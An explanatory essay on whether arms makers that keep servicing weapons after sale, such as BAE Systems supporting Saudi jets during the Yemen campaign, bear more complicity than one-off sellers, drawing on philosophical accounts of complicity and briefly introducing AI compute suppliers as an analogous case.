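# Ongoing maintenance and support as continuing complicity: arms makers and suppliers of AI compute

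## What is ongoing support, and when is a helper complicit?

Companies that make weapons usually keep working on them after the sale. They repair them, supply spare parts, install upgrades and train users, often for as long as the weapons stay in service. If a customer then uses a weapon to do something wrong, such as attacking civilians, the maker's part in it is harder to judge than that of a seller whose work ended at delivery. The role of companies that supply computing capacity to artificial intelligence (AI) developers is hard to judge for much the same reason, because they also keep supplying their customers long after the first contract.

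A dealer who delivers a fighter jet to an air force, collects the money and has nothing more to do with the aircraft or its buyer is a one-off seller. A manufacturer provides ongoing support if it delivers the same jet but keeps technicians at the base to get it ready to fly, week after week. BAE Systems' *Aircraft Maintenance Technician*, a job advert from the British arms manufacturer for a post at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia, describes such work. The technician traces faults on the Saudi air force's Hawk jets, removes and refits hydraulic and pneumatic parts, and returns serviceable aircraft in time for the day's flying programme. Local trainees learn on the job alongside the technician. The Hawk is a training aircraft, and nothing in the advert places the technician near an attack, but the advert does describe a supplier whose staff the customer relies on every day.

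### What suppliers do after delivery

Post-sale support is the maintenance, spare parts, upgrades, training and technical help a supplier provides after delivering a product. Some of it happens on the flight line, where aircraft stand between flights. According to a Royal Air Force news article, American crew chiefs there refuel and defuel the aircraft, launch and recover it, and look after its hydraulics, brakes and tyres.

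Heavier work takes the aircraft away from its squadron. *Transforming logistics support for fast jets* (2007), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how repair work was divided for two older jets, the Tornado and the Harrier. Repair was once split into four levels across many sites, from routine jobs at the squadron to upgrades at the manufacturer's plant. From 2004 the Ministry of Defence merged these into two. Air force staff alone did the "forward" repair at the squadron. Company and military staff did the "depth" repair together at a single hub for each type of aircraft. There they stripped and inspected the jet, overhauled it, fitted upgrades, rebuilt and painted it, and tested it before it went back.

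Where technicians work affects how directly their work is connected to a particular flight. A technician on the flight line may send off the aircraft that hits a market, while one in a deep-maintenance workshop returns a jet that will fly many missions and may never hear about any of them. Lewis and Templar (2018), in *UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces*, report such an arrangement during the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen that began in 2015. A former senior BAE Systems manager told them that uniformed Saudi staff did the basic maintenance at the forward base from which most of the missions flew, while aircraft needing deep maintenance went back to their main base, where expatriates worked on them.

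Spare parts and upgrades can come from much further away. Countries that fly the F-35, an American-led stealth fighter, draw on a global pool of spares, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025). The programme also provides their hardware and software updates. Unlike a repair, an upgrade can leave the customer with a more capable weapon than the one it bought, and this difference bears on responsibility.

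Trainers may end up doing the job they were hired to teach, which makes training a less distant kind of help than it sounds. A retired armourer, a technician who handles an aircraft's weapons, told Lewis and Templar that expatriates in Saudi Arabia had contracts as trainers but ended up doing operational work. When Saudi Arabia began bombing northern Yemen in 2009, managers stopped them from loading weapons, but the armourer said they continued to work late shifts getting jets serviceable. This is one person's recollection, and BAE Systems did not respond when the researchers put their findings to it.

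Lighthouse Reports' *EU's Invisible Links to Wars* points out that buyers of a jet generally pay for future updates, training and maintenance as well as the hardware. Sometimes the support has its own contract. Türkiye signed for 20 Typhoon fighters in October 2025, and the British government gave BAE Systems a contract for the training, support equipment and services the following March (Richardson, 2026, *Aviation programmes lead BAE Systems' H1 2026 results*). The commitments can last for decades. Britain took its first F-35s in 2012 and expects to fly the type until 2069. It has supplied Saudi Arabia under a series of government agreements since 1973, and the Saudi air force has relied heavily on British staff. In the 1985 agreement that brought the Tornado to Saudi Arabia, five of the twelve planned parts covered people, services and other work inside the country.

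Support contracts also differ in what the company commits to. Under a traditional contract, the customer pays for each batch of spares or repairs, so the company makes a long series of small sales. Under an availability contract, which the National Audit Office describes as the newer model for British jets, the company agrees to provide a set number of aircraft or engines, at a set standard, for the length of the deal. Because the company makes one large commitment and then spends years fulfilling it, it is less obvious when, if ever, it decides to continue its support.

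### Complicity and its parts

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed by another person or body, called the principal. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) gives the example of someone who lends a burglar the tools for breaking into a house. The burglar is the principal and the lender is an accomplice. On Gardner's account, both make a difference to the world, but the accomplice does so through what the principal does. This holds even when the accomplice initiated the wrong. A man who pays a hitman brings about a death, but the hitman is the killer, and calling the man who paid him complicit does not reduce the hitman's own responsibility.

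Contribution, in this sense, means help that plays a part in the wrong. If a burglar uses a borrowed crowbar, the lender has contributed, even if the burglar could have climbed in through a window without it. If the burglar never takes the crowbar out of the van, the lender has only tried to help. That may still be wrong, but Gardner does not count it as complicity. Some other philosophers also count help that could have made a difference. This dispute matters for suppliers because a spare part can sit unused in storage for an entire war.

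A helper can contribute to a wrong without knowing about it. If a woman lends her neighbour a ladder, believing that he means to clean his gutters, and he uses it for a burglary, she has contributed to the burglary, but hardly anyone would blame her. Lending it to him again after she has heard what he used it for would be very different, because she would know what she might be helping him do.

A helper who shares the wrongdoer's purpose knows about the wrong and also wants it to succeed. A burglar's brother-in-law who lends him a ladder in return for some of the jewellery shares his purpose, but a hire-shop owner who knows the plan and cares only about the fee does not. If the brother-in-law climbs the ladder too, he becomes a second principal rather than a helper. A company that services an air force's jets will probably resemble the shop owner more often, so whether it is complicit will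 often depend on whether knowledge is enough.

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the UN's principles for business, suggests that knowingly helping with a crime can be enough to make someone complicit under criminal law. According to the guide, the weight of international case law treats people as aiding and abetting when they knowingly give practical help or encouragement that "has a substantial effect on the commission of a crime". This definition does not mention wanting the crime to happen. The guide also records a looser, non-legal usage, in which the public calls a company complicit for benefiting from an abuse or keeping quiet about it. The stricter sense is the useful one here because the maintenance itself might contribute to an airstrike, while the profit on the contract may only be distasteful.

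Gardner also points out that the word "complicity" could cover justified contributions to a wrong, or only unjustified ones. He favours settling at least some questions of justification before calling anyone an accomplice. Under either definition, a supplier that has contributed to a wrong has to explain its contribution.

### Causing, contributing and being connected

The United Nations guide sorts a company's involvement in harm into three kinds, and what the company should do depends on the kind. A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about, as when a factory's waste is the main pollutant in a town's drinking water. It contributes when its activities help someone else do the harm. It is linked to a harm when it has done neither, but a business partner does harm connected with the company's operations, products or services. The guide's example of a link is a clothing company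 whose supplier, in breach of contract, subcontracts embroidery to children working at home.

The guide uses "cause" more narrowly than Gardner's essay, in which the man who pays the hitman also causes the death. In the guide's terms, he would be a contributor.

A company that contributes to a harm, or risks doing so, should stop or change what it is doing and help remedy any damage that results. A company that is only linked to the harm does not owe a remedy, but it should use its leverage. Leverage is a supplier's power to change what its customer does, including by threatening to stop supplying it. A garage that services a taxi firm's cars has some leverage if it can refuse further work until the drivers stop working sixteen-hour shifts, while a garage that sold the firm a car five years ago has almost none. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has similar guidelines for multinational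 companies. Under the passage reproduced in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. IV Paragraph 48*, a linked company should use its leverage and, where necessary, increase it, but whoever caused the harm remains responsible for it.

Having leverage is different from contributing, although the two can overlap. Gardner sees no general rule against counting a mere failure to prevent someone else's wrong as complicity. He thinks such a failure usually isn't complicity, because people can control their own conduct better than other people's. A supplier with a great deal of leverage may be an exception.

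The United Nations guide includes a case similar to servicing a weapon. Among companies accused of contributing to abuse, it lists one that built and maintained a detention camp where inmates allegedly suffered inhumane treatment. It classes the use of medical scans to find and abort female foetuses as a case where a company is only linked to the abuse. These examples are illustrations and don't establish a rule that maintaining equipment contributes to abuse while selling it only creates a link. The cases also differ in more than maintenance, because the camp company worked where the alleged abuse took place.

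In 2019 an airstrike on a migrant detention centre at Tajoura in Libya killed at least 50 people, and the United Nations suggested that a Mirage jet belonging to the United Arab Emirates had carried it out. Lighthouse Reports established that Emirati Mirages were in Libya, and uncovered a maintenance deal worth several hundred million euros between the Emirates and three arms companies, Dassault Aviation, Thales and MBDA. If the UN's suggestion is right, the Emirates were the principal and the companies did not cause the deaths. Lighthouse Reports believes that such deals have contributed to serious violations of international law. Its evidence shows that the companies agreed to support the fleet. To show that they contributed to this strike, one would also want to know what work they had done on the aircraft by then and what they knew about its use.

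### Compute, rented and owned

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training a model means adjusting its many internal numbers until its answers improve, and running it means using the finished model. Both need specialised chips, and frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, use very large numbers of them, linked together in data centres. A lab can rent compute from a cloud provider, which owns, houses and repairs the machines and sells access over a network, or it can buy chips from a vendor and run them itself. Cloud providers and chip vendors are both compute suppliers, and either may also provide software and engineering help. If a cloud provider closes a lab's account, the lab's work on the provider's machines stops. A chip vendor cannot take back chips it has sold, but it can refuse further sales, repairs and updates, including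 updates to firmware, the low-level software a device needs to work.

Selling chips therefore looks like selling a jet with a support contract. Renting out compute does not closely resemble either the dealer's or the manufacturer's business, because a cloud provider never finishes delivering.

The two industries already overlap. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* counts maintenance, repair, overhaul and training as part of the arms sector, along with design and production. It also includes cloud services that customers may use in or alongside weapons, classing them as products with both military and civilian uses. This covers a cloud provider working for an army, but doesn't settle what a provider owes when its customer is an AI lab and the possible harm has nothing to do with weapons.

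### The question in two parts

Is continuing support worse than a single sale, other things equal? A manufacturer that services jets for thirty years will usually earn more from them than a dealer who sold one and left, and will learn more about how the customer uses them. Either fact might explain a difference in blame. To isolate the support itself, we have to compare cases with the same jet, buyer, wrong and knowledge on the day of delivery. It is not obvious what else to hold equal. Technicians on a base learn things that a departed dealer never will, and a comparison that excludes this later knowledge may exclude what makes support different.

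A supplier's responsibility may be renewable, meaning that it arises again each time the supplier decides to continue. Suppose a manufacturer signs a twenty-year support contract in peacetime, after careful checks, and the customer starts bombing towns in the eighth year. If responsibility is settled at signature, the manufacturer can point to what it knew in the first year, but if responsibility is renewable, it must also answer for its support in the eighth year and later. Much then depends on what counts as a decision to continue. Signing an extension plainly does, and approving a shipment of spares probably does too. It is harder to say whether the supplier is making a decision when an availability contract still has twelve years to run, or when a cloud account stays open until somebody closes it.

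How bad the servicing is compared with the sale doesn't settle when the manufacturer is responsible for it. Someone might hold that thirty years of servicing is no worse than selling the jet, since the sale made the rest possible, and still think that the manufacturer has to justify itself again every year. Someone else might think the servicing much worse than the sale, yet trace all the responsibility for it to the day the manufacturer promised to do it.

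## How far do air forces depend on suppliers after delivery?

A supplier's decision to keep maintaining an air force's jets matters most when the air force could not keep them flying without help. A maker that withdraws its technicians loses income but changes little if the air force can do the repairs itself. But if the jets would otherwise be grounded within a fortnight, each further week of work helps keep them in the air. Saudi Arabia is an unusually well-documented case. Britain had supplied just under half of its combat aircraft, and British companies were still maintaining them when the bombing of Yemen began in 2015.

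### British staff in Saudi Arabia

Lewis and Templar interviewed former officials, company managers, technicians and armourers in 2016 and 2017, all anonymously. They compared these accounts with government papers, job specifications and the online CVs of people working in Saudi Arabia, and estimated that around 7,000 people supported the Saudi forces. BAE Systems employed 6,200 of them, including Saudi nationals and 22 serving members of the Royal Air Force (RAF) on loan to the company. About 500 worked for an Airbus subsidiary on communications for the Saudi National Guard, which is separate from the air force. Another 200 or so were British civil servants and military personnel who oversaw contracts or advised Saudi commanders.

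Many of the 7,000 therefore had nothing to do with getting a jet ready to fly. BAE Systems technicians told the researchers that only 5 to 15 expatriates worked in the operational Typhoon and Tornado squadrons, apparently in each squadron.

The clearest evidence for the Tornado, a strike aircraft, is a BAE Systems job specification from February 2017. It made an armaments controller at Dhahran, in eastern Saudi Arabia, responsible for monitoring maintenance on 81 aircraft and their weapons equipment, and required knowledge of how to support Tornados at forward bases. A Saudi company overhauled Tornado airframes in Riyadh, while BAE Systems upgraded the aircraft at Dhahran and at its factory in Warton, in northern England. The Typhoons flew from Taif, in the west of Saudi Arabia. CVs from there describe British weapons supervisors and armourers, and a BAE Systems employee who ran a flight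 line of 24 Typhoons.

A CV is an employee's own description of the job, and a job specification lists what the post requires, which may differ from what the employee did on a particular night. Lewis and Templar found no evidence that British employees chose targets, flew in the aircraft or released weapons.

BAE Systems also withdrew its staff from some tasks. British support for the Saudi stock of one British-made type of cluster bomb, a weapon that scatters many small explosives over a wide area, stopped at the end of 2008 as Britain prepared to ban cluster bombs. An armourer and a former defence official both described a definite withdrawal. A second, partial withdrawal, from squadrons in combat, began when Saudi Arabia bombed northern Yemen in 2009. In 2009 and 2010, according to the retired armourer who described working late shifts on the jets, expatriates stood behind the Saudi crews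 as they fitted weapons and quietly warned them if they saw a safety breach coming. For the war that began in 2015, the evidence that foreign staff stayed close to the aircraft comes mostly from documents. One job specification still listed loading munitions onto Tornados, although that could have meant loading for training flights.

The British government has described limits on the support its own personnel gave. The Ministry of Defence's *Saudi Arabia* (2019), a written answer to a question in Parliament, concerns RAF staff on loan to BAE Systems. Six of them were giving routine engineering and training support for aircraft and crews assigned to operational squadrons. According to the ministry, they did not directly support those squadrons "when engaged in the war in Yemen", and did not prepare aircraft for operations, load weapons or take part in planning sorties.

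This answer is compatible with most of what Lewis and Templar report, because it covers six people and leaves out the thousands employed by BAE Systems itself. It is harder to reconcile with a serving RAF technician's CV that the researchers read in January 2017, which listed supervising the loading of weapons on Saudi Typhoons among the duties of a post that began in 2014. The CV gives no destination for those aircraft, and the rule may have tightened by 2019. Either way, a ban on loading bombs has little bearing on how much the Saudis needed the British, since most of the work of keeping a jet flying is done before any bombs are loaded.

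### The claim that no jet would fly after a fortnight

The best-known estimate of Saudi dependence comes from Channel 4's *Britain's Hidden War*, a documentary broadcast in April 2019. A technician who had left BAE Systems a few months earlier, after working on Typhoons at Taif, said that without the British "in 7 to 14 days there wouldn't be a jet in the sky". He estimated that the British did about 95 percent of the work and said the rest was handling bombs. After every mission, technicians had to do checks ranging from updating software to inspecting the explosives in the ejector seats, and replace worn parts with spares flown in from Britain.

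This is a forecast by someone who knew the work at first hand but had not seen it stop. He was talking about the number of aircraft the Saudis had and the demands of a war, so his estimate applies to a large fleet in heavy use. It also covers only the Typhoons, because the American-made half of the air force had its own support.

Others who knew the Saudi air force agreed with him in general terms. Yahya Assiri, a former Saudi officer who had kept the Typhoons at Taif supplied with spares, told Channel 4 that the Saudis could not keep the type in the air without the British. He has since become a human rights campaigner and a critic of the Saudi government. Mark Roberts, an Australian weapons trainer, said that Westerners had done nearly all the work on the Tornados, but he had been there about fifteen years earlier. *UK arms to Saudi Arabia* (2025), a page by the British pressure group Campaign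 Against Arms Trade (CAAT), quotes Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who thought in 2018 that the air force would be grounded if either Washington or London halted "the flow of logistics". None of the three gave a number of days. Roberts was describing the loss of people, Riedel the loss of supplies, and Assiri the loss of both.

Some of Lewis and Templar's evidence suggests less dependence on suppliers. The former senior BAE Systems manager who credited Saudi staff with the basic maintenance at the forward base also said that the number of expatriates working on the jets had "dwindled significantly" in five years. It is also hard to see how 15 people in a squadron could do 95 percent of the work on its jets, unless most of the British technicians belonged to other units on the base. The two former employees may have been describing different bases or aircraft,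 but the 95 percent figure is better treated as one man's impression than as a measurement.

BAE Systems told Channel 4 that it provided equipment, support and training under agreements between the two governments, and that this did not involve "military operational activity". The company addressed its responsibility but did not say how long the jets could have flown without its support.

Under ordinary safety rules, an aircraft is grounded when an inspection falls due and nobody qualified can sign it off, which could plausibly happen to a busy fleet within two weeks. A government at war might fly its aircraft anyway and accept more accidents, or save its remaining parts for a few jets. The technician's estimate is therefore most believable for a whole fleet flying at full pace under normal rules. A handful of jets could probably have kept flying for much longer.

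### Spare parts, owned and shared

At the start of the Yemen campaign in March 2015, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that Britain would try to meet Saudi requests for extra spare parts, maintenance and technical advice. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) quotes him promising help "in every practical way short of engaging in combat".

For the Tornado, some of those parts came from Britain's air force, which retired the type in 2019. The Ministry of Defence told Declassified UK, an investigative news organisation, that since March 2015 it had released 2,295 "line items" (entries in a stock list or order, each of which may cover more than one part) of surplus Tornado stock to BAE Systems for Saudi aircraft. Daily Maverick's *Days after Khashoggi killing, British military sold crucial spare parts* (2021), which published the findings, also mentions a government document suggesting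 sales of 2,323 spares in 2019 alone, so the total is uncertain. Between 2018 and 2020 the ministry made 16 deals, about one every ten weeks. The largest, for 116 parts, dates from 5 October 2018, and another for 88 parts followed two weeks later.

Geoff Currums, a retired RAF squadron leader who had taught Saudi pilots, reviewed the records for Declassified UK. He called the parts "absolutely critical" to continuing operations in Yemen because the production lines for Tornado equipment had closed, apart from those BAE Systems owned. Without the sales, the company would have had to find the parts elsewhere or make them. This suggests that refusing the sales would have caused delay and expense, and perhaps grounded some aircraft, but nobody outside the programme knows how many spares the Saudis already had. The sales also made a later cut-off less effective, because Britain cannot easily get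 parts back after delivery and the fleet can use them to fly for longer without British help.

Countries that fly the F-35 are in a different position because they do not own a stock of spares. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *F-35 Program* (2023) that all the operators draw on one global pool, which the US Department of Defense owns and the main contractors manage. Partner countries buy access to the pool, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The department owns each part until a technician installs it on an aircraft, as Air Force Times notes in *Auditors*, a report on the same audit. Sharing was meant to lower costs, according to *The global F-35 effort*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

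A manufacturer in one participating country supplies a part to the pool, and the part goes to a base or regional warehouse, which may be in another country. When a squadron needs it, the pool's managers send it out under common allocation rules. If it later breaks, a repair depot can fix it for use on another jet, quite possibly one belonging to a third country.

A country that makes F-35 parts can therefore stop supplying the pool, but while it supplies the pool it cannot reliably keep its parts from a particular operator. The United States comes closest to having that power because it owns the stock, but the 2023 audit found that the American office running the programme did not track the pool's parts at more than 50 sites and relied on the contractors' records. One contractor had lost over a million parts, worth more than $85 million, since 2018. Changing how the programme works is also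 slow. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) counts nearly 100 rules for dividing its costs, and every participant affected must consent to any departure from them.

The American F-35 fleet also gives some idea of what happens when parts run short, even though suppliers have not cut it off. Its mission capable rate, the share of time in which an aircraft can perform at least one of its assigned missions, fell from 67 percent in the 2021 financial year to 44 percent in 2025. The causes included a shortage of spares, slow repairs, corrosion and new jets whose software was late. Because the suppliers were still cooperating fully, this four-year decline cannot show how fast readiness would fall if they withdrew.

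### What happened when support stopped

The most complete cut-off of a modern fighter fleet from outside support began in Iran in 1979. Iran had bought 80 F-14 Tomcats, large American interceptors, and received 79 before the revolution that year. Within about a year, it lost the American contractors who helped maintain them, the manufacturer's help and the legal supply of military spares, which the US government blocked after the seizure of the American embassy in November 1979.

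Readiness fell sharply, but when Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran sent F-14s against it and kept using them throughout the eight-year war. The number that could fly at any one time is disputed. Western estimates from the mid-1980s often put it below 20, yet 25 reportedly flew over Tehran in a single parade in February 1985. Later histories that draw on Iranian airmen's recollections are also more favourable than the wartime estimates. The embargo caused only part of the decline, because the new government had also dismissed, imprisoned or driven abroad many of the people who knew how to fly and maintain the aircraft.

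Iran began with a large stock of spares that the Shah's government had bought, although the loss of American logistics staff reportedly made parts hard to find in the warehouses. Its technicians, many of them trained by Americans, stripped parts from some F-14s to keep others flying. They learned to overhaul components and make some of their own, and tried to adapt a ground-launched anti-aircraft missile for the jet because they could not replace its original long-range missiles. Smugglers brought in more parts, including a ring in San Diego that stole them from the US Navy until American investigators broke it up in 1985. After the navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts, and Congress then banned such sales, for fear that Iran would obtain them. Some Iranian F-14s were still flying in the 2020s.

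Iran's experience is evidence against a general rule that a fighter fleet collapses within weeks of losing its maker's support, but it does not refute the technician at Taif. The F-14 was a 1970s aircraft with far less software than a Typhoon. Iran was also fighting for survival, so it could accept a much smaller fleet and greater risks to its pilots. Saudi Arabia needed many aircraft ready every day to keep up its bombing campaign abroad. A cut-off that left it with 15 flyable Typhoons might have ended much of the bombing without grounding the whole fleet.

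The American limits on help for the Yemen campaign were much narrower. In November 2018 the United States stopped refuelling the coalition's aircraft in flight. The refuelling had let jets fly further or search longer for targets over Yemen, but it was an operational service, unrelated to maintaining the jets. Officials said at the time that American tankers had been refuelling only about a fifth of the coalition's aircraft, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had their own tankers. The Saudi government said it had asked for the change because the coalition could now refuel its own aircraft. The air campaign continued without any obvious loss of capability.

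In February 2021 President Joe Biden announced an end to American support for "offensive operations" in Yemen, including relevant arms sales. His administration held up two sales of precision-guided bombs, but American maintenance of Saudi aircraft continued because, the Pentagon said, the aircraft were essential to Saudi Arabia's air defence. The coalition already had bombs and its jets were still being maintained, so its capability was unlikely to fall quickly. Its bombing intensified in January 2022, shortly before a truce that April. The United States lifted its restriction on offensive weapons in 2024.

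Neither American decision tested what would happen if the maintenance stopped. The 2021 policy was also difficult to apply in practice, because maintaining a fighter for defence also keeps it able to attack. A jet serviced to intercept drones can bomb a target the next day. Saudi Arabia does need air defence. *Royal Air Force Deploys Typhoon Fighters to Saudi Arabia* (Gray, 2026) reports that Britain sent its own jets in October 2026 to help shoot down missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the coalition had been bombing. To stop the attacks and leave the defences intact, a supplier would have had to withhold something more specific than maintenance, such as bombs or the equipment for aiming them at the ground.

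### Learning to do the work locally

Saudi Arabia has been trying to reduce its reliance on foreign technicians for half a century. The 1973 agreement with Britain, under which BAE Systems' predecessor supported an earlier generation of jets, provided for Saudis to replace the expatriates. In 1980, British defence officials privately doubted that the air force would ever operate effectively "without substantial expatriate contract assistance". The company then had about 2,000 staff working with the air force. Lewis and Templar point out that this number had more than tripled by the time of their study, although a growing share of the staff were Saudis.

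More recently, local workers have taken on harder tasks. According to BAE Systems' *Typhoon repair in Saudi Arabia* (2014), a Saudi firm became the first approved repairer of Typhoon electronics outside Europe that year, but the approval covered only two of the aircraft's electronic units. A team at Taif later took on a much larger job, completing the overhaul due after 2,500 flying hours. This involves taking apart major sections of the airframe, inspecting and testing the structure, replacing worn parts and requalifying the jet for service. BAE Systems' Saudi business confirmed on 21 June 2026 that this was the first such overhaul outside the countries that build the Typhoon, according to Defence Security Asia's *Saudi Arabia Breaks Europe's Monopoly on Eurofighter Typhoon Heavy Maintenance*.

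The overhaul took 180 days, and 80 percent of the workforce were Saudi nationals, according to Defence Blog's *Saudi base completes first Typhoon heavy overhaul outside Europe*. The article attributes the percentage to Sulaiman Almuqeem, whom it describes as a Saudi defence professional. BAE Systems' support page, *Eurofighter Typhoon*, gives the same percentage for its Arabian Industries business, which employs more than 5,500 people in Saudi Arabia. The figure may therefore not be a separate count of the overhaul team. Even a separate count would not show who held the jobs that were hardest to fill. If the only people qualified to approve structural repairs were among the other 20 percent, the work could stop if they left.

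One completed overhaul is also a small start for a fleet of 72, and the fleet needs more than skilled labour. Forrester reports in *Saudi Arabia's Wahaj to work on Typhoon components* that another Saudi company can now make some Typhoon parts, from bolts and washers to more complex structural pieces, under a quality licence from BAE Systems. Saudi technicians could probably keep the jets flying for longer after a British withdrawal than they could have in 2019, but they would still have to find replacements for the imported parts and software updates.

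## Why might continuing support carry more responsibility than one sale?

An air force can depend on a company's technicians without the company being to blame for anything the air force does. Getting from dependence to responsibility takes an argument. Suppose that two companies each deliver the same kind of jet to the same air force in peacetime. One leaves, the other stays to service what it sold, and eight years later the air force starts bombing towns. Someone who thinks that the company that stayed has more to answer for could reason as follows:

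1. The servicer keeps making new contributions to what the air force does, while the one-off seller contributed once.
2. The servicer learns how the air force uses the jets, or could easily find out.
3. The servicer keeps the power to stop.
4. The servicer's work comes closer to the bombing than the sale did.
5. A supplier has more to answer for when it adds to its contribution, knows what it is contributing to, could hold back, and works close to the wrong.
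6. So the servicer has more to answer for than the one-off seller, other things being equal.
7. Each time the servicer decides to carry on, it contributes again, with up-to-date knowledge and a chance to stop. So its responsibility arises afresh each time.

The claims about contribution, knowledge, power and closeness are usually all true on a base like Taif, but each can be true without the others. A factory that makes bolts for the shared F-35 pool may contribute for decades without learning whose jets use them. A dealer who reads about a bombed town in the newspaper may know as much as a technician on the base, but no longer has anything to withhold. A manufacturer with a software key that the jets need to start could stop the whole fleet without doing any work on it. A smuggler who delivers a crate of bombs on the morning of a raid is closer to the raid than an engineer in an overhaul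 workshop, even if he never supplies the air force again.

A company that provides support can nearly always end its own contribution by not sending the next shipment or by bringing its technicians home. Whether that would end the bombing depends on how well the air force can manage without it. Iran, for example, kept some of its F-14s flying for decades without their maker's support. But the argument depends only on the company's power to end its own contribution. A company whose departure would change nothing still chooses whether to take part, although it has much less leverage.

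### How Lepora and Goodin grade a contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, the philosophers Lepora and Goodin (2013) give the most detailed account of how to weigh contributions to other people's wrongs. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz 2023) sets out their minimum conditions. The helper must voluntarily do something that contributes causally to the wrong. They must also believe, or have good reason to believe, that the other person is doing wrong and that the help will contribute to it. Anyone who meets these conditions has a case to answer, though the help may still be justified.

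Above that minimum, contributions vary along several dimensions, one of which Lepora and Goodin call centrality. It is the combined probability of the possible routes to the wrong that require the helper's act, divided by the combined probability of all possible routes to it. An act that only some routes require is "potentially essential", like the presence of a back-up assassin, who is needed only if the first assassin's gun jams. Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what the helper could reasonably expect at the time, so the back-up assassin contributes even if the first shot kills. Similarly, a spare part that sits in a warehouse throughout a war counts as a contribution on their view, though it would not on Gardner's.

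A critic can fairly object that the original sale may be the larger contribution. A jet has to be delivered before anyone can service it, and an air force can usually find new technicians sooner than a new fleet. The sale also contributes to every raid the jet flies, whereas a repair contributes only until the repaired part wears out. The seller's contribution will therefore often be more central. But many servicers, including BAE Systems, also sold the jets, so their repairs add to what they contributed through the sale. The objection is stronger for an independent maintenance firm that never sold anything. Such a firm may well bear less responsibility than the manufacturer, depending on how the two compare on the other dimensions.

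Proximity, in Lepora and Goodin's sense, depends on how many chance events and human choices still lie between the helper's act and the wrong, rather than on physical distance. In the years after a jet is sold in peacetime, any number of elections, promotions and quarrels with neighbours might keep it from ever bombing a town. A repair finished the night before a raid leaves little time for anything to intervene. A programmer in England who sends the update that tonight's mission needs is therefore closer to the raid than a language teacher who lives on the base.

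The seller also does worse on irreversibility. An irreversible act can lock in what follows, so it can weigh heavily even when it comes early. The seller cannot get the jet back. A servicer cannot undo last month's repair either, but the repair's effect wears off, and the servicer can decline to repeat it. One might say that the seller should have been more careful on the day of the sale, because it would not get another chance to refuse.

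Timing matters because an act that follows one wrong can contribute to the next. Repairing a jet after a raid does not contribute to that raid, but it may contribute to a later one. Lepora and Goodin add that condoning a wrong can help to keep a wrongful practice going. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, makes the related point that conduct can express a view about what is permissible. In one of her cases, a woman drives a man to a bank so that he can rob it, and in doing so acts as though the robbery were permissible. A similar charge could be made against a company that extends its support contract a week after the first town burns, but not against one that only sold the jets in peacetime. This may add little to the company's responsibility, since it could condemn the bombing publicly and go on fixing the jets, and most people would think the repairs mattered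 more than the statement.

Lepora and Goodin also distinguish helpers who do only what the principal's plan requires of them from helpers who adopt the plan and adjust to what the principal is doing. Servicing pushes a company towards the second pattern, because a maintenance schedule has to follow the flying programme. If technicians work late because the air force is flying more raids, they are responding to the campaign, unlike a supplier that made a delivery eight years earlier and did nothing more.

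In a later summary of the book's position, Lepora and Goodin (2017) write that contributions also vary in frequency. This directly supports the idea that repeated help counts for more than a single act, other things being equal. They do not explain there how to count the repetitions, which is difficult.

### The formula, with invented numbers

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity depend on four things: how bad the principal's wrong is, how far the helper is responsible for contributing to it, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the principal's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their formula as an equation:

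CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness, RF is the responsibility factor, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is the extent of shared purpose. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that the principal's act was wrong. If the helper fails any of these conditions, the responsibility factor is zero, which makes both terms of the equation zero. This is consistent with the book's statement that such a helper bears no blame for complicity.

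Lepora and Goodin count as knowledge what the helper could and should have known, meaning what was possible to find out and worth the time and effort. A company with people on the flight line can find out a great deal by asking them. So servicers can know more in this sense even if no one at head office has read the reports.

The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the principal is to blame for it. In one of the book's examples, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. A pilot who bombs a town because his commanders would otherwise shoot him may also have an excuse, but it does not excuse the company that serviced his jet.

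It would be unwise to rely too heavily on the equation, because it doesn't multiply shared purpose by the badness of the wrongdoing. Read literally, it adds as much blame for sharing a bicycle thief's purpose as for sharing a mass murderer's. This matters little for an ordinary commercial supplier, which wants only its fee, so its shared-purpose term is roughly zero.

The first term is enough for a worked comparison, in which every number is invented. Suppose that in the eighth year an attack on a town could happen in three ways. There is a 50 percent chance that the air force would use the jet serviced by the company's technicians, a 20 percent chance that it would use the jet serviced by its own technicians, and a 30 percent chance that it would use artillery instead. The sale is necessary for the first two, so its centrality is 0.7, while the company's servicing is necessary only for the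 first, so its centrality is 0.5. The other weights below are guesses of the kind anyone making this comparison would need, and multiplying them together is only one way to combine them.

| | Peacetime seller | Servicer in the eighth year | Seller who foresees the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Proximity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra weight for irreversibility | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
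| Contribution (product of the three) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Badness of the attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blame | 4.2 | 36 | 75.6 |

The servicer's score of 36 covers only its work in the eighth year, not any responsibility for having sold the jet. It is still nearly nine times the peacetime seller's score, mostly because the servicer knows more. If the servicer knew as little as the seller did on the day of delivery, its score would fall to 8, about twice the seller's, and small changes to the guesses could reverse the order. For example, raising the sale's proximity from 0.2 to 0.4 would put the seller slightly ahead. So servicing is not clearly worse than selling if both companies know the same amount. The argument that it is worse is much stronger if we assume each company knows what it normally would.

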